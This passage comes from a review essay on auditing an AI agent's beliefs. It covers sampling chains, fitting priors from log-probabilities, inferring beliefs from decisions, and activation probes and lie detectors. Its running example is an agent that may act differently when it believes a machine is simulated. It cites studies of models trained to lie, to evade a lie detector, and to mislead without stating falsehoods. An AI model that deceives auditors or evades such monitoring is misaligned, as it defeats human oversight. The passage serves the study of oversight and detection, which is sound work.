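More recent work suggests that many models' answers are far from random draws. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. GPT-4o could describe the distribution accurately when asked, so a misreading of the instruction doesn't explain these results.

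Post-training widens the gap between a model's answers and the target distribution. Jang and colleagues measured this gap as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every training stage, the average distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More pretraining on code did not increase this distance for another model, Qwen2.5. The chain method's main assumption is therefore least safe for the assistants and agents that auditors are most likely to care about.

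Newer models also do poorly on *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether a model's repeated answers match a target distribution. The top model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, scored 41% when the prompt named the distribution and 26% when the model had to infer it from the context. The second condition is closer to prior elicitation, where the prompt doesn't name a distribution either.

A model that always gives the more probable answer could seriously mislead an auditor about its prior that a machine is real rather than simulated. Suppose an experimenter shows the model a log, asks whether the machine is real, draws the next log from a machine of the kind given in the answer, and repeats. If the model's prior for "real" is 1% and a log multiplies the odds by 20, the probability rises to 17%, so the model answers "simulated". With a prior of 4%, the probability would rise to about 45% and the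 answer would be the same. With either prior, every chain ends at "simulated", wherever it starts. The model passes Cui and Yu's test, and the auditor reports that it assigns zero probability to a real machine.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) found that one to three GPU-hours of training substantially improved how well a model samples, even on distributions that were not in the training, while changes to the prompt or to how tokens are picked had limited success. Training is an awkward remedy for an audit, because the trained model is no longer quite the one in use.

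Alternatively, the experimenter can supply the randomness. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) proposes a version of the chain in which the model accepts or rejects bets. The experimenter picks a random alternative to the current value and a random stake between $0 and $100, then asks whether the model would pay the stake to win $100 if the alternative is more plausible than the current value. A model that is 70% sure it is should accept any stake below $70. Because the stake is random, the chain then moves to the alternative 70% of the time, even if the model would always answer the same bet the same way. In the first trial, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to accept and reject at random. A larger model that reasoned before answering did somewhat better, so the idea may suit current models, but this is not yet strong evidence.

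The same work shows another gap in the test of varying the start, because a chain can converge without a coherent prior behind it. In its basic form, the method of Choi and colleagues describes something through several variables, such as a cat's breed, age, coat and hours of sleep, and has the model redraw one variable at a time given the others. If every value always keeps some probability, the chain settles on a single distribution from any start, even when the model's answers contradict each other and no joint distribution fits them all. The researchers call the result a compromise among the answers.

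### Working backwards from probabilities

The inverse-problem method of Cheng and colleagues, which produced the cipher result in the first section, doesn't need random answers. It reads the probability that the model gives to every possible answer, and works backwards from these to a prior. For prompt i, the equation is

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + ηᵢ.

Here yᵢ contains the log odds that the model gives to each answer against a reference answer, u contains the prior log odds, and δᵢ contains the logarithms of the likelihood ratios for the evidence in the prompt. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with an extra term ηᵢ for noise. The estimate of u is the value that minimises

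Σ ‖yᵢ − u − δᵢ‖² / (2σ²) + τ‖u‖² / 2,

where σ is the size of the noise and τ sets a mild pull towards equal odds. The researchers find the minimum numerically, but it also has a simple form. With m prompts, u = Σ (yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²). When there are many prompts, this is practically the average of the model's log odds after subtracting the evidence.

The difficulty is that the researcher has to supply δ, and any mistake about how the model weighs evidence becomes an error in the estimated prior. The researcher therefore can't use the equation to distinguish a model that used the customer log properly from one that started with higher odds and ignored it.

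Cheng and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, which they generated from a chosen prior over 26 cipher shifts, evidence that favoured shifts of 12 or 18, and noise. The method recovered the prior to within its stated uncertainty, while the evidence skewed a plain average of the answers. This shows that the fitting works when the equation is true, but it doesn't test whether the equation describes a language model, because the data came from the equation.

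The experiments on real models avoided the problem of δ by using prompts that should favour no answer. In the cipher experiment, each model read 200 random strings, and its preferences among the shifts were consistent enough to give narrow margins of error. But every prompt used the same wording, which said the text "was encrypted using a Caesar cipher". That phrase may be evidence for the traditional shift of 3. The recovered prior includes any such effect, and the margins of error don't show how much the result would change with different wording.

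The other experiment used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of questions about social stereotypes. The researchers used only the questions whose text doesn't contain the answer. For example, a text might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop, followed by the question of which one was struggling with a phone. The researchers sorted the possible answers into stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unknown, and estimated a separate prior for each of six subjects, such as age and religion.

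The benchmark's usual score is roughly the stereotyped share of answers minus the anti-stereotyped share, so it doesn't show how often a model answers "unknown". A model that gives 55% stereotyped answers, 40% anti-stereotyped and 5% "unknown" scores 15 points, and so does one that gives 20%, 5% and 75%, though it guesses far less often. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion, but rarely chose "unknown" for disability and mostly chose it for religion. Gemma 3 1B often looked nearly unbiased because it guessed in both directions about equally.

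This is useful for studying bias, but it uses the term "prior" loosely. The young man and the old man are hypotheses about who was struggling. "Unknown" is a decision not to guess, and post-training could make that answer more frequent without changing which man the model assigns the higher probability. The ratio between the other two answers is probably a better guide to the model's prior. The same would apply to an agent that could answer "real", "simulated" or "can't tell".

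Cheng and colleagues call the recovered prior a surrogate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defends this kind of approach because a Bayesian model can help explain a system that is only roughly Bayesian. That seems right if the surrogate predicts something new. A prior fitted to prompts without evidence would be much more convincing if it also predicted the model's answers once evidence was added, as the forecasts in the experiment with variable names did. Cheng and colleagues leave prompts with informative evidence to future work.

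### Asking for the prior directly

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked language models to state their priors. They wanted to use data from very few patients to build simple medical prediction models, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. For each weight, the researchers asked a language model for its best guess and a standard deviation, repeated the question with 100 versions of the task description, and combined the answers into one distribution.

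The stated priors contained real knowledge. One task was to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from private home-sensor data that the language models could not have seen in training. With the stated priors, the prediction model became accurate more than six months earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior.

Capstick and colleagues then checked whether GPT-3.5 Turbo used its stated priors when it made predictions itself. They told it to act as a linear model, gave it 25 random sets of measurements with no patient data, and calculated the weights that best explained its predictions. They did this five times for each of the 100 task descriptions, which took 12,500 predictions per task. They compared these weights with the stated priors on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1.

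| Task | Difference between stated prior and prior in use |
|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |

The weights implied by GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions were often centred near zero, so the model could say that a measurement mattered and then predict as if it barely did. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had the knowledge but could not apply it while predicting, and the success of its stated priors supports this explanation. The model is old, though, and the task required it to do arithmetic on invented measurements. A current model that can work through the calculation might well be more consistent.

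Jang and colleagues found a similar gap with opinion surveys. When they had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as many simulated respondents and pooled the answers, the resulting distributions were at an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking the model once for the whole distribution reduced this to 0.22, so asking it to describe the public is the better way to learn about the public. But an auditor needs to know which beliefs an agent acts on, and an agent can describe the world accurately while acting on different beliefs, so the audit also needs evidence from the agent's decisions.

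### What access each method needs

Iterated in-context learning requires only the model's text answers, but many of them. Zhu and Griffiths' design takes 1,200 answers per question, and testing whether the starting point matters multiplies that by the number of starting points. The method also requires controlling the temperature, or at least knowing it. Asking the model for its prior takes fewer queries (100 prompts per task in AutoElicit), but checking whether the model uses that prior does not.

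The inverse-problem method needs the log-probability of every candidate answer. Anyone can get these from a model with public weights, the kind Cheng and colleagues used. Companies that sell access to closed models decide how much to reveal. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, users can set the temperature or see log-probabilities only when the model's reasoning is switched off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out the temperature setting. Users of these models can't switch off reasoning. They also can't write the beginning of the model's answer, which rules out experiments that have the model complete an unfinished reply.

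Even where log-probabilities are available, they can mislead if the model reasons before it answers. A model that has reasoned to the conclusion "simulated" will probably give that word a probability close to 100%, however uncertain it was at the start. Switching the reasoning off avoids this, but then the auditor is studying a different configuration from the one customers use. The remaining option is to let the model reason many times and count its answers, which works badly for rare ones. If a model would answer "real" once in 10,000 times, an auditor who collects 1,200 answers has only an 11% chance of seeing that answer.

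## Recovering beliefs from decisions

Economists and philosophers have long tried to infer what people believe from what they choose, and their methods also apply to AI agents. An agent's choices depend on its goals as well as its beliefs, so to infer the beliefs, an observer has to know the goals, assume them or set them.

### Two theorems about consistent choice

*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes how the statistician Leonard Savage combined two earlier results. One derives a person's probabilities from the bets they accept, assuming that they value money. The other derives a person's utilities, which measure how much they value each outcome, taking the probabilities as given. Savage derived both at once from an agent's ranking of acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. The ranking must obey several axioms. For example, if two acts have the same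 outcome whenever a machine is simulated, the choice between them may depend only on what happens when it is real. An agent that obeys all the axioms chooses as if it had given every state a probability and every outcome a utility, and then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

Abraham Wald, also a statistician, reached a similar conclusion from the weaker requirement that a policy not be dominated. A policy is dominated if some other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. As *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) explains, Wald proved that in decision problems meeting certain strong conditions, every undominated policy is optimal under some prior.

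For example, the agent from the first section earns 1 point for attacking a simulated machine, loses 3 for attacking a real one and gets nothing for not attacking. Customer logs are on 80% of real machines and 4% of simulated ones.

| Policy | Average score if real | Average score if simulated | Best when the prior for "real" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attack | −3 | 1 | below 1.6% |
| Attack unless there is a log | −0.6 | 0.96 | between 1.6% and 61.5% |
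| Never attack | 0 | 0 | above 61.5% |
| Attack only if there is a log | −2.4 | 0.04 | (no prior) |

The last policy is dominated, because attacking only machines without a log scores higher on both kinds of machine. Each of the other three is best under some range of priors, but the ranges are wide. If an auditor knew the scores exactly and saw the agent attack every machine without a log and spare every machine with one, the auditor could conclude only that the agent's prior for "real" was between 1.6% and 61.5%.

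The agent may not have any probabilities. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, points out that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even when using the minimax rule, which picks the policy with the best worst case. In this example the minimax policy is never to attack, so an agent that followed the rule out of pure caution would behave just like one that was at least 61.5% sure that machines are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that the probabilities in Savage's theorem may likewise be quite disconnected from the agent's actual beliefs, but adds that they may still be the best explanation of the agent's choices.

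### Belief and cost

Usually the auditor doesn't know the scores either. Suppose a medical agent decides whether to order a test, and a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of disease is p, ordering the test has the lower expected harm when p × r > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1). If r is 5, the threshold is about 17%, so an agent that puts the probability at 20% orders the test. If r is 1, the threshold is 50%, and an agent that puts the probability at 60% orders it too, so the two agents look the same to an observer.

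Watching the two agents treat more patients may not distinguish them. An agent orders the test when its odds of disease times its cost ratio r is greater than 1. This product is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 for the first agent and 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 for the second. A reassuring symptom that multiplies the odds by 0.75 would lower the products to 0.94 and 1.13, so only the second agent would still order the test. But if the first agent's r were 6, both products would start at 1.5. If the agents also weighed evidence in the same way, the products would stay equal and the agents would make the same decision for every patient.

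The problem is general. The expected utility of an act a is Σ P(s) u(a, s), where the sum runs over the states s. Take any other prior Q that rules out the same states as P, and replace the utility u(a, s) with

v(a, s) = u(a, s) P(s) / Q(s).

Then Σ Q(s) v(a, s) equals Σ P(s) u(a, s) for every act a, so an agent with Q and v makes the same choices as an agent with P and u.

Savage's theorem yields a single prior only because it assumes that each outcome has the same value in every state. When an outcome's value varies with the state, economists call the utility state-dependent. Tsakas (2023) describes this as an identification problem, because choices reveal beliefs only if the observer assumes that utility does not depend on the state. Tsakas proposes adding a proxy, a second unknown that does not matter to the agent once the original question is settled, and using the agent's beliefs about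 the proxy to infer its beliefs about the original question. Baccelli (2015) argues in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that a complete solution needs preferences that choices cannot reveal.

The assumption looks doubtful for AI agents. Deleting a file is harmless in a sandbox and may be serious on a company's server, and developers presumably want their agents to value the two cases differently. A defender of Savage could count "file deleted in a sandbox" and "file deleted on a real server" as two outcomes, but then each could occur in only one of the two states, and the assumption that an outcome has the same value in both would be trivially true.

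The right fix after an incident depends on whether the agent's beliefs or its values led to the action. An agent that attacks a real machine because it thinks the machine is simulated needs a better prior or better evidence, such as clearer labels on real machines. If it attacks because it gives the harm little weight, clearer labels will do little, and the developer has to change what the agent values.

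### Extracting a model of the environment

An observer who sets an agent's goals does not have to guess them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They also show how to extract that knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is its depth. The agent must always respond the same way to the same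 goal and history. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent doesn't have to satisfy Savage's axioms, which most current systems violate.

Suppose an agent can attempt a login that succeeds 30% of the time, and an auditor wants to recover that figure. The auditor sets an either-or goal. The agent can start with action A, and the login must then succeed at most k times in the next 20 attempts, or it can start with action B, and the login must then succeed more than k times. The first action commits the agent to one alternative, so it shows which one the agent treats as more achievable. The chance of at most five successes is 42%, and the chance of at most six is 61%, so a perfect agent starts with B when k is 5 and with A when k is 6. The auditor can infer from this switch that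 about 6 of 20 attempts succeed, or 30%. The same procedure works for any action in any state.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the estimate for the login is off by at most 7 percentage points. An auditor can recover an accurate model even from an agent that often fails, if the bound on its failures holds for long enough goals. The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the bound is about 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent does not have to learn such transitions. This matters for auditing because many of the accidents worth worrying about are rare.

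Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must achieve in the next step.

The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth of goal an agent could handle. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

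The procedure recovers the true behaviour of the environment, which limits its use for finding an agent's mistakes. An agent with badly wrong expectations would fail at many goals, so the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for agents that do nearly as well as possible according to their own model of the world. This variant recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But it assumes that the agent has such a model and follows it closely, which is much of what an auditor wants to find out. Both versions show that the agent's policy contains the recovered information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

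### Randomised agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of these assumptions. The agent may now choose its actions partly at random, and it may not see which state it is in. If p is the probability to be recovered and the goals involve n attempts at the action, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

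For the login and 100 attempts, this gives 7 points when δ is 0.1 and 13 points when δ is 0.45. The proof requires δ to be below one half, because at one half an agent could flip a coin between A and B every time and reveal nothing about its beliefs.

For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The auditor can offer a choice between one successful login and several failures in a row. At a success rate of 30%, three failures in a row have a probability of 34%, so the agent prefers them to one success. Four in a row have a probability of 24%, so it prefers the success. Those two choices place the success rate between 28% and 32%. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

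The result about hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that nothing penalises delay, so after its first action the agent can do as well as possible at these goals by moving at random. It needs to know the odds only for the first choice. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could act optimally without knowing the underlying world.

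The theorems also don't establish whether an agent thinks its surroundings are real. Both require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent in a simulation can't reach the real world through its actions. The theorems cover how an environment responds to the agent's actions, but not the agent's prior over which environment it is in.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the more modest claim that a single number for each case can predict a language model's answers to many different questions about it. In the first of three tasks, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it read about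 a social-science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Nine models answered the same 16 questions about each of 500 cases per subject. In three questions, they estimated how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice of ranges. In one, they made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other 12, they made decisions on stated terms. Four of these gave a probability threshold, four gave how bad one error was relative to the other, and four offered a bet. The terms were matched across the three groups. For example, a model that maximises its expected score would make the same choice whether it was told to screen at 20% or above, told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1.

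The researchers stated the costs to try to fix the model's utility, so that they had only its belief left to infer. A model that accepts a bet to win 9 points or lose 1, but declines a bet to win 4 or lose 1, acts as if the probability of winning were between 10% and 20%, provided it values the points as instructed.

For each yes-or-no question j, Smolin and Wilder fitted

log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log(z / (1 − z)).

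Here z is the inferred belief about the case, and α_j and β_j are constants for question j, with β_j positive so that a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers set the scale of z by assuming that the model's stated probability equals z on average. After fitting the constants, they inferred z for new cases from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

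For the most capable models, one number per case was enough to predict the answers. When two cases had different answers, the predictions put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict. Allowing two numbers per case made no noticeable difference. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate for a subject or a way of stating the terms that the researchers had left out of the fit.

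Asking models directly for a probability also worked better than the earlier results with GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Framing affected the decisions of weaker models, whose probability threshold was often higher for accepting a bet than for making the equivalent screening decision. The strongest models largely lacked this framing effect, and their decisions implied thresholds close to those in the instructions.

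Stating the costs doesn't fully separate belief from utility. Suppose a model has instructions to screen at a probability of 20% or above, but screens only when its stated probability passes 40%. It may be reluctant to screen, or it may act on a belief of 20% and report it as 40% when asked. The fit can't distinguish these explanations, because it takes its scale from the stated probability.

An audit of the agent's belief about whether a machine is real or simulated would face a further difficulty, because the question could change the belief it was supposed to measure. The harm from a missed diagnosis is not evidence of whether a patient is ill, but telling an agent that the loss from attacking a real machine is ten times the possible gain suggests that the machine may well be real, or that someone is testing the agent.

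### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether the inferred belief belongs to the model's weights, which all its conversations share, or to one running instance with its own text so far. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per subject, without asking for a probability. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times.

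Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. In a follow-up, the researchers predicted decisions from stated probabilities and probabilities from decisions. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the decision and the probability followed the same piece of reasoning, but answers that followed a different piece still helped.

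So an agent's belief depends partly on its weights and partly on the reasoning in that instance. If the probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 points, differences in reasoning would account for a standard deviation of about 7, which could easily move an agent across a decision threshold. Bayes' rule doesn't describe this change in belief, because no outside evidence arrives during the reasoning. An ideal Bayesian would have drawn every conclusion from the patient's profile at once. If an auditor questions a fresh copy of an agent after an incident, that copy may have reasoned its way to a different belief from the copy that acted. Both models in this experiment are weaker than the best in the study, and the effect could differ in stronger ones.

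### Stated beliefs against actions

Other researchers have found models acting against their stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, first checked that seven models could place a sensible bet. The models had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that gave heads a 25% chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro put all of it on heads, which maximises expected winnings. Only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

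The researchers then asked the models for probabilities of real future events, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. Next, they offered the models bets at the market's odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and for the GPT models the share was often below half. The bets still followed some pattern, because each model mostly kept to the same side when the researchers changed the utility function it was supposed to maximise.

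Some of this conflict could be reasonable, because the market's odds are new evidence. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability and then sees a market price of 80%. If it keeps that estimate, it should bet against the event. But if it started from even odds and treats its own information and the market's as independent, its odds become 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of about 86%, and it should bet on the event.

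That explanation doesn't apply to the second experiment, which offered no new evidence. The models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool, but were supposed to search only if unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their measured confidence was low. But Mistral Small's stated confidence had almost no relationship to whether it searched, and neither did Llama 3.1 8B's confidence as measured from its token probabilities. In a third experiment, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. The models were only moderately more likely to stand by the answers they were confident in, and the two Gemini models did no better than the small open ones.

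Pal and colleagues also found that good calibration hardly predicted consistent action, with an average correlation of 0.17 between the two across their experiments. They think the methods for measuring confidence may miss whatever the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They suspect that both explanations are partly right.

It is hard to prove that an agent's decisions conflict with its stated beliefs when nobody knows its utility, but *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) gives a test. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to have the disease more often than the other 60, the model's decisions used information that its 30% left out. This holds whatever the model's utility is, as long as it depends only on the diagnosis and whether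 the patient is ill, because if the 30% reflected everything the model knew about the disease, its decisions would carry no further information about who was ill. The test also requires the model's choices to shift towards diagnosing the disease as its stated probability rises.

Yamin and colleagues tested four models (two versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout) on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first requirement. The failures were small for the GPT-5 versions and DeepSeek R1, where knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by 5% to 6% on average. The reduction was 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the second requirement. The researchers acknowledge that a model that met both requirements could still be misreporting its beliefs on purpose.

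These results are more compatible than they first appear. Pal and colleagues tested older models, and Smolin and Wilder also found poor coherence in weaker models. The two studies also measure different things. For example, a model might accept a bet to win 2 points or lose 1 only when its stated probability of winning is above 50%, though the bet breaks even at 33%. Pal and colleagues would count every refusal between 33% and 50% as a conflict, whereas Smolin and Wilder would fit a threshold of 50% and predict the same refusals correctly.

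Reasoning probably matters too. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before every answer, while Pal and colleagues allowed only a single-letter answer in some of their confidence measurements. Recent strong models probably do act on something close to a single degree of belief, at least when they can reason first and all the facts are in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions, and it is still unknown whether the same holds for an agent many hours into a task, with tools and a long history of its own actions.

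### Coherence without accuracy

A coherent belief can still be false. About 18% of the patients in the kidney test had the disease. A model that doubled every patient's odds of disease, in both its stated probabilities and its decisions, would be just as predictable as one that got the odds right. Yamin and colleagues likewise note that a decision-maker can hold an inaccurate belief in good faith. Only the theorem of Richens and colleagues connects the recovered model to the truth, and it assumes that the agent succeeds.

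Coherence can even make a false belief more dangerous. Suppose half of an agent's targets are real, but the agent gives almost all of them a 5% chance of being real. If its actions only loosely follow its beliefs, it will sometimes hold off for no good reason and spare a real machine, whereas a coherent agent with the same belief will attack nearly every time.

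## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

An agent's answers and actions reflect its goals and training as well as its beliefs. Researchers have therefore also looked for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it reads text. Their main tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from those numbers.

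### Training a probe

To train a truth probe, a researcher runs thousands of labelled statements through the model, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). For each one, the researcher records the activations h at a chosen layer, usually at the last word, since only that position has received information from the whole sentence. The simplest kind of probe then computes

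p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model itself doesn't change. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers call it a "truth direction".

If the probe does well on new statements, the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones. But that information may concern something other than truth, and the model may not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, demonstrated the first problem with Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their probes, trained on other subjects, correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific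 statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to between 53% and 60%.

A probe that ignored negation would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would have been wrong on every fact it had classified correctly before negation. These probes scored roughly halfway between that and guessing. They may have learned partly that "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, which is true of both the original sentence and its negation.

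### Truth directions without labels

Labelled statements restrict training to questions that people can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, in work that is now mainly of historical interest. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and looked for a direction that gave the pair probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low value of

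(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency condition that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second term rules out the easy solution of giving everything 50%. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

Across five models, the method answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers filled a prompt with wrong answers to mislead one of the models, that model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's stayed above 82%.

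The main objection is that properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of being believed by most Westerners. Like truth, this property holds for only one of the two statements when the question is clear, so the method could find popular opinion instead of truth.

The formula is also a poor fit for recovering a prior, because it penalises uncertainty. An agent that gives "real" 17% and "not real" 83% is perfectly consistent, but the second term still adds 0.03, and training can reduce that penalty by pushing the probabilities towards 0% and 100%. The formula also doesn't determine which side means "real" and which means "not real". Burns and colleagues reported accuracy under whichever labelling scored higher. An auditor could end up with two groups of machines and no way of telling which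 group the model treated as real.

### Four conditions for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on questions the model ought to know, such as whether Paris is in France.
- Coherence: "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same probability when its two halves trade places, and a claim and its negation shouldn't both come out as probable.
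- Uniformity: a direction that separates true from false claims about cities should also work for claims about numbers.
- Use: the model should act on the state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should recommend something else.

The probes trained with labels met the accuracy condition on their original subjects, and the method of Burns and colleagues started from coherence. Neither accuracy nor coherence was enough alone. Work cited by Herrmann and Levinstein also provides some evidence against uniformity, because the truth direction differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

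The accuracy condition is awkward for an auditor looking for false beliefs. The auditor has to show that a probe is accurate on easy questions, where the model is right, before trusting it on an unfamiliar server, where the model may be wrong. Uniformity would justify that step, but it is the condition with evidence against it.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that probes need categories specified by people, while a model may use distinctions for which people have no concept. A probe could also miss a distinction that is simple to describe. For example, if an agent sorted machines by whether anyone would score its work, a probe for "real" would detect only part of that distinction.

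### Probes on models that lie

If a model says one thing and believes another, a good probe should find the belief. Testing whether a probe does this requires models whose beliefs are known. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say so without believing it. They looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

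The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One reasons that its user is female and uses feminine endings when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.50. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when an instruction in the prompt made a model lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

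A model can also be deliberately trained to defeat a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the paper's own detector, and recommends using the detector as one signal among several in an audit. Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false.

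### Beliefs with a known right answer

Researchers can check an internal belief much more strictly when they know exactly what the model should believe, as they can with hidden Markov models, the processes with unseen states described earlier. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point must work out what comes next.

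| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

All three observers make the same prediction, but for different reasons. The third is certain of the hidden state and knows that the next digit is random. If η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states, the exact update after a token x is

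η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

This update is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that can change at each step. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and calculated the correct posterior over those states for every input. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities, using 20% of the inputs. On the other 80%, the map reproduced the fractal pattern that the correct posteriors form. When the researchers shuffled which posterior went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

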